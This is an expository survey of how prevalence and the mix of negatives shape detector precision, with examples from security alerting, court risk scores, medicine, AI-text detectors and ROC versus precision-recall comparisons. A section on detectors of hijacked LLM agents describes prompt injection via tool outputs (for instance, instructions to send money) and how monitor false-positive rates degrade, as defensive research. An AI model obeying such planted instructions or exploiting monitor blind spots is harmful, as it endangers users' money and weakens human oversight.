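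Axelsson expected the problem to persist, since faster computers produce more log entries without attracting proportionally more intruders. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still treats low base rates as a primary cause of analysts' fatigue. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues report that six of one tool's rules raised 15,060 alerts in one week on one company's network.

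High precision is possible in this field, though. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organizations graded 1,088 of a Microsoft system's alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. That system investigates incidents that other tools have already picked out, and it raised alerts in 15% of them. Real attacks are presumably much more common among such incidents than in raw logs. A detector may therefore not need Axelsson's false-positive rate if other tools have already removed most of the negatives, and this result doesn't show that any detector has reached that rate.

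### Why such low rates are hard to reach

Take the two bell curves of equal width again, this time with centres 2.90 standard deviations apart instead of 3.61. The AUROC is then 0.98, which means that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative 98% of the time. On a balanced test set, a threshold halfway between the centres classifies about 93% of cases correctly. Most people would call that a good detector. At a prevalence of 0.01%, stricter thresholds give:

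| False-positive rate | Recall | R/f | Precision at 0.01% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 | 72 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.43 | 430 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 0.21 | 2,100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 0.09 | 8,700 | 46% |

Each tenfold cut in f raises the likelihood ratio less than tenfold, because the stricter threshold also misses more positives. Even when the detector misses 91% of the positives, more than half of its alerts are false. To get a recall of 0.90 with half of the alerts true, the detector would need an AUROC of about 0.995 at a prevalence of 1%, 0.999 at 0.1% and 0.9998 at 0.01%. These AUROCs are close together, but the detector has to separate the two classes much more cleanly at a prevalence of 0.01% than at 1%.

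In this model, a strict enough threshold can reach any precision, but this is no longer true if a few negatives score just like positives. If the detector cannot distinguish one negative in 10,000 from a positive, those negatives raise alerts as often as positives do. The false-positive rate f is then at least R/10,000 at every threshold, so R/f cannot exceed 10,000. At a prevalence of 0.01%, this limits precision to about 50%.

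### Predicting rare violence

Many real tools have likelihood ratios in the single digits. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the odds form to the risk scores that US courts consult when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. For at least half of the "high risk" labels to be correct, the likelihood ratio must be at least k, which is 19 if 5% of defendants would be re-arrested for a violent felony, 32 if 3% would, 49 if 2% would and 99 if 1% would. Pollanen puts the actual share at 2–5% in most jurisdictions and the likelihood ratio of current tools at about 2 to 6.

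The evidence for the second figure comes partly from COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Pollanen used scores and outcomes that the news organization ProPublica had published for 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS labelled as "high risk" 39.6% of those who later reoffended violently and 9.2% of those who didn't, a likelihood ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). Since 17.3% of this group reoffended violently, precision was 47%. With the same likelihood ratio, precision would be 18% at a prevalence of 5%, 12% at 3% and 8% at 2%. At 3%, courts that detained everyone labelled high risk would detain eight or nine people for each violent offence they prevented. To reach 50% precision at that prevalence with the same recall, COMPAS would need a false-positive rate of about 1.2%.

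Recalibrating the scores to match observed frequencies doesn't help. Pollanen proves that any adjustment that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at the corresponding threshold, because exactly the same people get the label. Recalibration may turn a score of 8 out of 10 into an accurate 12% probability, but it adds no information about who will reoffend.

The "wall" is less absolute than the name suggests. The mathematical part is Bayes' rule rearranged, which holds for any detector, and Pollanen acknowledges that it is standard in epidemiology. The claim that tools fall short is empirical and applies to the thresholds that courts use. A stricter threshold would raise the likelihood ratio. Pollanen responds that, for another widely used tool with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.66, a threshold strict enough for 50% precision would flag very few people and miss most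 of those who reoffend. If anything, this understates how many it would miss. If the scores of people who do and don't reoffend followed bell curves of equal width, with a slightly better AUROC of 0.70, a likelihood ratio of 32 would require a threshold that catches about one future offender in 50,000.

The projections below 17.3% also assume that a likelihood ratio from Broward County, where the definition of violent reoffending was broader, holds for violent felonies elsewhere. Pollanen had no data to check this. The outcomes also come only from people whom judges released, who may be less dangerous than those they detained. Doubling the prevalence from 3% to 6% would still leave a required likelihood ratio of about 16. For re-arrest on any charge, which happens to 20–30% of defendants, the required ratio is only 2.3 to 4, which existing tools can reach.

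Pollanen adds that uneven policing can lower the likelihood ratio for one group. In a worked example with invented parameters, two groups reoffend at the same rate of 3%, and the tool catches 62.4% of future offenders in each. Heavier policing gives the innocent members of one group more arrests and charges on their records, so the false-positive rate is 14.8% in that group and 1.1% in the other. As a result, precision is 11% in the more heavily policed group and 64% in the other. In the Broward data, the false-positive rate was 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants, which is consistent with the mechanism but doesn't establish that policing caused the gap.

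### Counting messages, sessions or users

As with Finley's districts, prevalence and the false-positive rate both depend on what counts as a case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector has a recall of 0.90 and at least half of its alerts must be true, f can be at most 0.063% when it judges a user's whole week and 0.009% when it judges single messages.

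The weekly limit looks easier to meet, but a user's week contains many messages. If a detector flags each harmless message with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alert in n messages is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message, a user's chance of at least one false positive is 1% over 10 messages, 9.5% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. Keeping that chance to 0.1% over 1,000 messages requires a false-positive rate of about one in a million per message.

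Suppose one user in 1,000 sends a single harmful message among 1,000, and the detector has R = 0.90 and f = 0.1% per message. Its likelihood ratio is 900 for messages. Flagging every user with at least one alert catches 96% of the harmful users but also 63% of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio for users is only 1.5. Precision is 0.09% for messages and 0.15% for users. Counting by user makes the event 1,000 times more common, but almost all of that gain is lost because any of a harmless user's 1,000 messages can trigger a false alert.

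In practice, false alerts are concentrated among certain users, which greatly reduces the share of users flagged. A novelist who writes about murder may trigger a violence detector every day, while most people never do. If 1% of harmless users trigger false alerts on a tenth of their messages and nobody else triggers any, the false-positive rate per message is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 messages each, the detector has flagged 1% of harmless users instead of the 63% expected if messages were independent.

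False alarms in repeated cancer screening seem to accumulate almost as fast as they would if they were independent. *Preliminary Results of a New Auxiliary Mechatronic Near-Field Radar System* summarizes a New England study in which 6.5% of mammograms were false alarms and the risk of at least one reached as much as 43.1% after nine screenings, compared with 45% under independence. In Spain, the rate was 10.6% at the first screening and 3.8% at later ones, and the estimated risk over ten screenings was 32.4%, compared with 37% under independence. Both risks are lower than independence would give, as one would expect if some women are more prone to false alarms than others.

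A detector can also check many attributes of one person at once. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person matches a suspicious pattern on each attribute with probability 0.5%, and the system flags anyone with 15 or more matches. An innocent person matches five attributes on average and has a 0.0226% chance of being flagged. That is far higher than the chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance, about 3 in 10³⁵, because any 15 matches trigger a flag. A city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 false alerts, or more than 80,000 if the system checked twice as many attributes and kept the threshold at 15. Pollanen assumes that matches are independent, but people's movements and purchases are not.

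Operators can avoid the independence assumption by measuring false alarms in the unit they care about. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* for a monitor that checks a language model's output step by step. They count a safe output sequence as a false alarm if the monitor raises an alert at any step. They choose the threshold from a sample of complete, labelled sequences, so the measurement already includes any clustering of alerts within a sequence. One of their experiments set false-alarm targets between 5% and 50%, which would be far too high for a rare event. If 0.1% of conversations were unsafe, a monitor with perfect recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 2%.

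The choice of unit can also decide whether a positive exists. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that become visible only when someone reads several messages or conversations together. If each message is harmless on its own, a tester who labels single messages would record only negatives.

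## When does the false-positive rate itself change?

The false-positive rate f is an average over the negatives the tester collected, so it changed when the 900 negatives added to the small balanced test were easier or harder than the original 100. The limits on f worked out above are for an f that stays fixed for a given detector and threshold.

To see how the average moves, sort the negatives into kinds. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the share of all negatives that belong to each kind, and f₁, f₂ and so on the share of each kind that the detector flags. Then

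f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

The shares w₁, w₂, … are the *negative mix*. Adding negatives of one kind moves f towards the false-positive rate for that kind, so f stays the same only if the detector flags the new negatives as often, on average, as it flagged the old ones. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula, but in practice f tends to change with it, because a tester who collects more negatives seldom gets exactly the same mix.

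Precision can be split up in the same way:

precision = R/(R + k₁f₁ + k₂f₂ + …)

where k₁ is the number of negatives of the first kind per positive, and so on. Each kind contributes its own false alerts.

### Hard and easy negatives

Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 phishing emails. It also flags 10% of 1,000 hard negatives, such as genuine password-reset messages. The tester then adds 99,000 easy negatives, such as notes between colleagues, and the detector flags 0.1% of those.

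| Negatives | False positives | f | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hard | 100 | 10% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 hard and 99,000 easy | 199 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The detector now raises about twice as many false alerts for the same 90 correct ones, even though specificity rises from 90% to 99.8%. An easy negative is a hundred times less likely to trigger an alert than a hard one, but there are 99 times as many easy negatives, so the two kinds produce about the same number of false alerts.

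f and k must therefore refer to the same negatives. Mixing the two rows gives precisions that the detector doesn't have on either set. Combining f = 10% from the first row with k = 1,000 from the second gives 0.009, and f = 0.2% with k = 10 gives 0.98.

The share of hard negatives also matters a great deal when it is small. With the same recall and the same two rates, and k fixed at 1,000:

| Share of negatives that are hard | Specificity | Precision |
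|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 99.8% | 0.31 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 98.9% | 0.08 |

Specificity falls by one percentage point from the first row to the last, while precision falls to a sixth of its first-row value. So a tester who knows both rates exactly, but knows the share of hard negatives only to within a few percentage points, still can't tell whether half the alerts will be correct or only one in thirteen.

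### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures how the mix of negatives affects a new kind of security tool, detectors of hijacked AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, and reading what they return. An attacker can hijack the agent by planting instructions in the returned text, for example to send money. The detectors score the record of an agent's tool calls after the session ends, and sessions that trigger an alert go to a human analyst.

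Abbasi and colleagues first audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the data, or from about five negatives per positive to about one negative per six positives. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share. The audit was a targeted search, not a systematic review, so it may have missed some evaluations. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small share of real sessions, but nobody knows how small, and their main example of 2% (k = 49) is an assumption.

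They ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a public set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical settings. The test set has 831 attacked sessions and 825 negatives, of which 600 are benign and 225 are hard. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacked training sessions, then used Bayes' rule to calculate precision at lower attack rates. One detector, a logistic regression on the tools the agent called and features such as session length, had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

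That false-positive rate is a weighted average of two very different rates. The detector flagged 0.118 of the benign sessions and 0.387 of the hard negatives, and the mixture formula gives (600 × 0.118 + 225 × 0.387)/825 ≈ 0.191, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

| Negatives in the test | f | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| 73% benign, 27% hard | 0.192 | 0.076 |
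| Hard only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

Replacing the benign negatives with hard ones lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would. The middle row isn't a neutral estimate, since the 27% comes from how its creators built the benchmark. If only 5% of a company's harmless sessions were hard, the formula would give a precision of about 0.107. The detector would therefore perform poorly with any mix of harmless sessions, though how poorly depends on the mix.

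The detector flagged failed attacks, a third kind of negative, at a rate of 0.218. Abbasi and colleagues scored these separately, but an operator who wants alerts only for successful hijacks would have to count them as negatives. They could be numerous. At the security centre described above, failed break-in attempts set off about 3,500 times as many alerts as successful attacks.

The most striking change in f came from a detector that Abbasi and colleagues didn't train. AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, has a language model judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. Its standard rule flags a session if the model answers no for any action. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, this rule flagged 31.3% of the AgentDrift negatives but only 3.8% of the benign sessions from AgentDojo, a second benchmark with recorded runs of commercial models. Recall was almost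 the same on both, at 0.874 and 0.883. At a 2% attack rate, these results imply a precision of 0.054 on AgentDrift and 0.320 on AgentDojo, so someone who had run only one of the tests would badly misjudge precision on the other.

### Negatives that the test set lacks

If a kind of negative is missing from the test set, its weight in the formula is zero, so its false-positive rate does not affect the reported f. Its weight may be large in use. Abbasi and colleagues examined this with tools that were not in the detector's training data, as would happen whenever a company connects its agents to new software.

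Hiding the names of more and more tools in the same test sessions, until the detector recognized none, raised the logistic regression's false-positive rate from 0.192 to 0.657. The false-positive rate of a small neural network that reads the tool calls in order rose from 0.045 to 0.737. At a 2% attack rate, the network's precision had been 0.238. With the higher false-positive rate, its precision could not exceed 0.027 even if it caught every attack.

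The network failed because it represents every unfamiliar tool by one placeholder, and no training session contained an unfamiliar tool. Training therefore never gave the placeholder a sensible value, and it pushed harmless sessions' scores far towards the "attack" side. Abbasi and colleagues trained a second version with a random fifth of the tool names replaced by the placeholder, and its false-positive rate stayed between 0.053 and 0.070 however many names they hid. This repair fixes only the placeholder problem, and false-positive rates can rise without it. Another detector, which reads the full text of each step and has no untrained placeholder, had a false-positive rate of 0.001 on the ordinary test. When Abbasi and colleagues withheld a whole domain from its training, the rate rose to between 0.046 and 0.106 in three of the five domains. In the other two, its recall dropped instead.

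All of the AgentDrift figures come from synthetic sessions written by one language model. Each category of session carries traces of its own template. For example, the text "2026" occurs in 74% of the benign training sessions, 5% of the attacked ones and none of the hard negatives. A word-counting classifier could exploit such traces, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift with no false positives. On AgentDojo its AUROC was 0.520, barely better than guessing, and no other detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance there. A security team therefore shouldn't expect the rates of 0.118 and 0.387 in its own logs. Precision depends on the mix in any setting, because the relationship is arithmetic, but the size of the effect in real traffic hasn't been measured.

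### Spectrum effects in medicine

Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out in 1978 that a study with too narrow a range of sick or healthy people can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why. Many diseases are a matter of degree. A doctor diagnoses diabetes, for example, when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. Because every measurement has some error, a person with a true value of 6.9 will often test positive, while a person with a value of 5 almost never will. Other false positives come from look-alike conditions. A blood marker that helps doctors diagnose heart failure also rises in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs. Specificity therefore depends on the share of healthy people tested who are near the cut-off or have a look-alike condition.

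Referral changes the false-positive rate and the prevalence together. Suppose that, of 10,000 people, 100 have a disease, 900 have a look-alike condition and 9,000 are well. A test flags 90% of the first group, 20% of the second and 1% of the third. Family doctors refer 80% of the first two groups to a hospital, because their symptoms are the same, and 2% of the people who are well.

| | Everyone | Referred patients |
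|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 100 | 80 |
| With the look-alike condition | 900 | 720 |
| Well | 9,000 | 180 |
| Prevalence | 1% | 8.2% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Referral removed nearly all the easy negatives and few of the hard ones. Prevalence is eight times higher among the referred patients, but precision rose only from 0.25 to 0.33. A doctor who assumed that the 97.3% specificity still held at the hospital would have predicted a precision of 0.75.

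Real data show the same tendency. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, which found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in eight of them. In all eight, specificity was lower where the disease was more common. Pooled over all 23, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point of extra prevalence. One of the eight covered CT scans for blood clots in the lung. Between the study with the lowest prevalence (25%) and the one with the highest (82%), estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58% while sensitivity rose from 69% to 98%. Those figures imply that precision rose only from about 88% to 91%, whereas it would have reached 99% if sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their low-prevalence values.

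A later, much larger analysis of 6,909 studies found the same pattern. The odds that a test correctly cleared a person without the disease were about half as high (0.47 times) in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest. If specificity is 90% in the lowest quarter, that corresponds to about 81% in the highest. Neither analysis shows that prevalence *causes* the difference, and it would be strange if it did, because specificity is calculated only from people without the disease. Referral is one plausible cause. Another is an imperfect reference test, which labels some sick people healthy. Most of these studies also had a far higher share of positives than a screening programme or a network monitor would meet (the median prevalence in the smaller review was 37%), so they are a weak guide to specificity when one case in 10,000 is positive.

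If the pattern did hold for rarer events, the false-positive rate and recall would both fall. A test developed on hospital patients would usually have a higher specificity in the general population, and a lower sensitivity, because early and mild cases are harder to detect. Studies that pick their negatives for convenience err in the opposite direction, overstating specificity because those negatives are easy to classify. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, 10% of whom have one. The first study compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. With these figures, a family doctor would expect 78% of positive results to be correct. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of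 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers that share to 50% at the same 10% prevalence.

### False positives that differ between groups of people

False-positive rates can also differ between groups of people, and the overall rate doesn't show which group is wrongly flagged more often. A well-known case is software that tries to tell AI-written text from human writing. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on human-written essays: 91 for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays.

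Suppose these rates held in a school where non-native speakers write 5% of the honest essays. The overall false-positive rate would be 0.05 × 61% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 8%, much closer to the rate for native speakers than to the rate for non-native speakers. Yet about four in ten false accusations would be against non-native speakers. A school with a larger share of non-native speakers would measure a higher false-positive rate from the same software.

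Liang and colleagues thought that the cause was *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. AI text tends to be predictable, and so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested this in Czech and found that non-native writers produced less predictable text than native ones, because language models predict grammatical errors poorly and there are many ways to make them in Czech. None of the three types of detector tested was systematically biased against non-native writers. A simple word-frequency detector, for example, flagged 8.7% of non-native essays and 6.2% of essays by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be chance.

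The kind of text mattered far more. The same detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts like the ones it was trained on, mostly news and magazine articles, but 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

A large test on English essays found that the bias varies by detector. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 systems on 41,743 essays by American school students, about a quarter of them English-language learners. Most systems gave learners' essays higher AI scores, usually by a small margin, and the effect was strong in four. Those four were also poor detectors, with AUROCs from 0.26 to 0.81 on a separate benchmark, where two did worse than guessing. The best system, with an AUROC of 0.994, scored learners and other students almost identically. The gap was also small in Chambers and Kelley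 (2026), *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, where a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums on Reddit and 1.5% of other Reddit posts. Chambers and Kelley could not confirm which writers were autistic.

Editing a non-native speaker's English doesn't reliably reduce false positives. For *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) obtained academic manuscripts by non-native speakers from a commercial editing service, along with versions corrected by native-speaking editors. They ran 13 detectors on the texts from 2018 to 2022, which almost certainly contain no AI text. At the detectors' standard settings, false-positive rates on the unedited manuscripts ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. If the detectors simply penalized non-native English, editing should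 have lowered all their rates. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it doesn't show how large the gap between the groups is.

In some tests, detectors wrongly flag native speakers most often. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that detectors set to catch 90% of AI text wrongly flagged 8.0% of formal essays by native writers and 7.1% of academic papers, but only about 0.1% of texts by non-native writers and of texts in African-American English. The detectors seem to have reacted to formal prose, regardless of who wrote it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), which deals with Russian text, argues that researchers look for unfairness along attributes of the writer, such as language or dialect, and so may overlook the conditions in which people write. The 2023 comparison is open to that criticism because its two groups differed in age and task as well as first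 language.

Newer commercial detectors do much better on the original essays. The detector company GPTZero, whose 2023 software was among the seven, reported in November 2026 that its current version flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of 10,402 American student essays held out of training, including 914 by English-language learners. For longer texts, GPTZero quotes its competitors' own false-positive rates, which are 1.4% for non-native and 1.3% for native writers at Turnitin, and 0.02% and 0.00% at Pangram. These are vendors' tests on well-known public collections. A false-positive rate of zero also means little without the recall, because a detector that never flags anything has the same rate.

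The best independent evidence comes from essays that were not collected to test detectors. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two detectors on applications to an American master's programme. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have been used, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

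That result is only weakly reassuring. The data set covers 7,462 applicants over six cycles, so if the cycles were of similar size, 0.8% of applicants in the first three is only about 30 people, too few to reveal a modest gap between groups. Isley and colleagues also chose GPTZero's strictest setting because it had kept the false-positive rate below 1% on these same applications. Also counting its less confident verdicts and its "mixed" label as positives raised the false-positive rate per essay about tenfold.

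## Should detectors of rare events be compared by ROC or precision-recall curves?

A detector has a different operating point at every threshold, so people comparing two detectors before choosing thresholds usually compare whole curves or the areas under them. ROC curves and precision-recall curves are both common. For rare events, they can rank the same two detectors in opposite orders, and researchers have argued for twenty years about which to trust.

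### What the two areas measure

As the threshold drops, the ROC curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A detector that guesses flags positives and negatives at the same rate, so its curve is the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. A perfect detector reaches a recall of 1 before it flags any negative, which gives an area of 1. On the precision-recall plot, guessing gives a precision equal to the prevalence π at every threshold, so the curve is a flat line and the AUPRC is also π.

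Testers can calculate both areas from a list of the cases sorted from highest score to lowest. AUROC is the share of negatives ranked below each positive, averaged over the positives. Average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, is the precision among the cases from the top of the list down to and including each positive, averaged the same way.

Suppose a classifier ranks two positives and eight negatives, and the positives come first and third. AUROC is (8/8 + 7/8)/2 = 0.94, and average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Now replace each negative with ten that score nearly the same as it did. The lower positive drops to twelfth place, but 70 of the 80 negatives are still below it, so AUROC is still 0.94. Precision at that positive is now 2/12, and average precision falls to 0.58.

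An AUPRC therefore means little without the prevalence. A value of 0.30 is worse than guessing on a balanced set, but 300 times better than guessing at a prevalence of 0.1%. In *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, Altman (2026) pooled a German and a Chinese collection of heart recordings to train a detector for a rare electrical abnormality. The abnormality occurs in 0.32% of the German recordings and 0.16% of the Chinese ones, and Altman warns that this twofold difference makes average precision incomparable between them.

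### The case for precision-recall curves

The most frequently cited argument for precision-recall curves comes from Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. They compared two algorithms on a cancer-detection data set with very few positives. The ROC curves looked similar and close to perfect, but the precision-recall curves showed that one algorithm was clearly better and that there was a lot of room for improvement. They explain that the false-positive rate divides false positives by the huge number of negatives, so a large increase in false positives barely changes it, whereas precision compares false positives with true positives.

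"The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves" (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) includes an example in which the two areas rank a pair of detectors differently. With 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the first detector has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, because it ranks over half of the positives very high. The second has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of 0.038. Someone with time to check 20 alerts would want the first detector, despite its lower AUROC.

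The same paper proves that one detector's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is never below the other's. This holds because, on a fixed test set, a lower false-positive rate at the same recall means fewer false positives and so higher precision. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross.

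Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated such a pair. They drew scores from bounded distributions that happen to give very simple ROC curves. Detector A has f = R⁴, and detector B has R = 1 − (1 − f)⁴. Both have an AUROC of exactly 0.8. The simulation used 1 and 10 negatives per positive, and the formulas extend the comparison to 1,000:

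| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at f = 10% | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Recall at f = 1% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Recall at f = 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| AUPRC at k = 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| AUPRC at k = 10 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| AUPRC at k = 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.003 |

Detector B has the higher recall only at thresholds that flag more than about 28% of negatives. Those thresholds are unusable for a rare event, but B's gains there offset all its losses at stricter thresholds when the detectors are compared by the area under the ROC curve.

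Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that a ROC plot also looks the same whether most of a detector's alerts are right or wrong. Detector B finds half of the positives at a false-positive rate of 16%, which is one point on its ROC curve. At that point, about 75% of its alerts are correct if there are 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, but only about 25% are correct if there are 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives.

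They then re-examined five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which code for short regulatory molecules. The first test set had 819 real genes and 11,060 negatives, made by shuffling the letters of real genes' sequences. The second had 111 real genes and 13,444 negatives from a worm's genome, all of which another program had picked out as plausible.

| Program | AUROC, shuffled negatives | AUROC, worm genome | AUPRC, shuffled negatives | AUPRC, worm genome |
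|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |

On the worm genome, RNAmicro has the best AUROC, but MiRFinder has twice its AUPRC. MiRFinder can find a quarter of the genes with a precision of about a quarter, which at 121 negatives per positive implies a false-positive rate of around 0.6%. Few readers would examine that part of a ROC plot. RNAmicro is the only program whose AUROC rose between the tests, yet its AUPRC fell to a tenth of its earlier value. For the other four, AUROC also fell sharply, because the worm negatives are harder. The ROC curves therefore showed that most programs had got worse, but not how few alerts would be correct.

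Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism using data with rarer positives. In *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, they tested 20 combinations of classifier and oversampling method on each of three data sets, covering card fraud (0.17% positive), the location of yeast proteins (1.35%) and ozone levels (2.9%). AUROC was close to its maximum even for models that performed poorly, presumably as judged by the study's other scores. They recommend against using AUROC as the main metric when positives are this rare.

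A model can be good even if its AUPRC is much lower than its AUROC. Altman's detector had an AUROC of 0.950 and an average precision of 0.595 on a held-out set of 6,713 recordings. Guessing would have had an average precision of about 0.002, so 0.595 is a good result. It is also uncertain, because the set had only 14 positives and each accounts for a fourteenth of the average.

### The case for ROC curves

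Defenders of ROC curves say that their critics have mistaken a property of the data for a property of the detector. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, ran 1,000 simulations of each of three detectors of different quality on sets of 10,000 cases, with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive. Each detector's median AUROC was the same at every ratio, but the AUPRCs changed drastically. At the same point on one ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with 9 negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Anyone who knows that ratio can calculate precision from the point, so in their view the ROC curve leaves out no information.

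Richardson and colleagues repeated the exercise with a real program, Paragraph, which predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Changing the number of negatives by random sampling changed AUPRC but not AUROC. When they instead added copies of the lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same. They use this to explain why some earlier studies had found that imbalance inflates AUROC. Ecologists who model where a species lives, for example, had added negatives by enlarging the map, and many of the new locations were probably easy to rule out.

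That explanation is convincing, but it doesn't entirely favour the ROC curve. Padding the test set with trivial negatives increases AUROC, even though the detector gives the same alerts as before and is no more useful. It can't increase AUPRC, because adding negatives never raises precision at any threshold.

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, compared metrics across data of different prevalence and found AUROC to be the most consistent. This is expected because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, and it doesn't show whether AUROC measures the right thing.

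The most thorough defence comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Their first theorem puts both areas in the same form. Set the threshold t at the score of each positive in turn, let f(t) be the false-positive rate there and s(t) the share of all cases that the detector flags, and average over the positives:

AUROC = 1 − average of f(t)

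AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of f(t)/s(t)

The formula for AUPRC follows from the definition of precision. False alerts make up a share (1 − π)f of all cases and alerts make up a share s, so (1 − π)f/s is the share of alerts that are false, which is 1 − precision. The two areas differ only in the constant 1 − π and the division by s(t). AUROC weights every false-positive rate equally, while AUPRC gives it a weight of 50 where the detector flags 2% of cases and a weight of 2 where it flags half. Class imbalance enters the comparison only through π and s.

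Their second theorem is about single mistakes, where a negative ranks directly above a positive. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, which is 0.000001 with 100 positives and 10,000 negatives. The gain in average precision is the precision at that positive before the swap, divided by the rank of the negative and by the number of positives. With the same 100 positives, the gain is 0.005 if the negative is at the top of the list, and about 6,000 times smaller if it is at rank 1,000 with 80 positives above it.

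McDermott and colleagues state that fixing a higher-scored mistake always raises AUPRC more, which is slightly too strong for average precision. In a ranked list of four negatives, three positives, a negative and a positive, fixing the lower mistake adds 0.0139 and fixing the upper one adds 0.0125. Exceptions like this occur only when precision is higher further down the list, which happens when a detector gives its top scores to negatives, so the result holds for most detectors.

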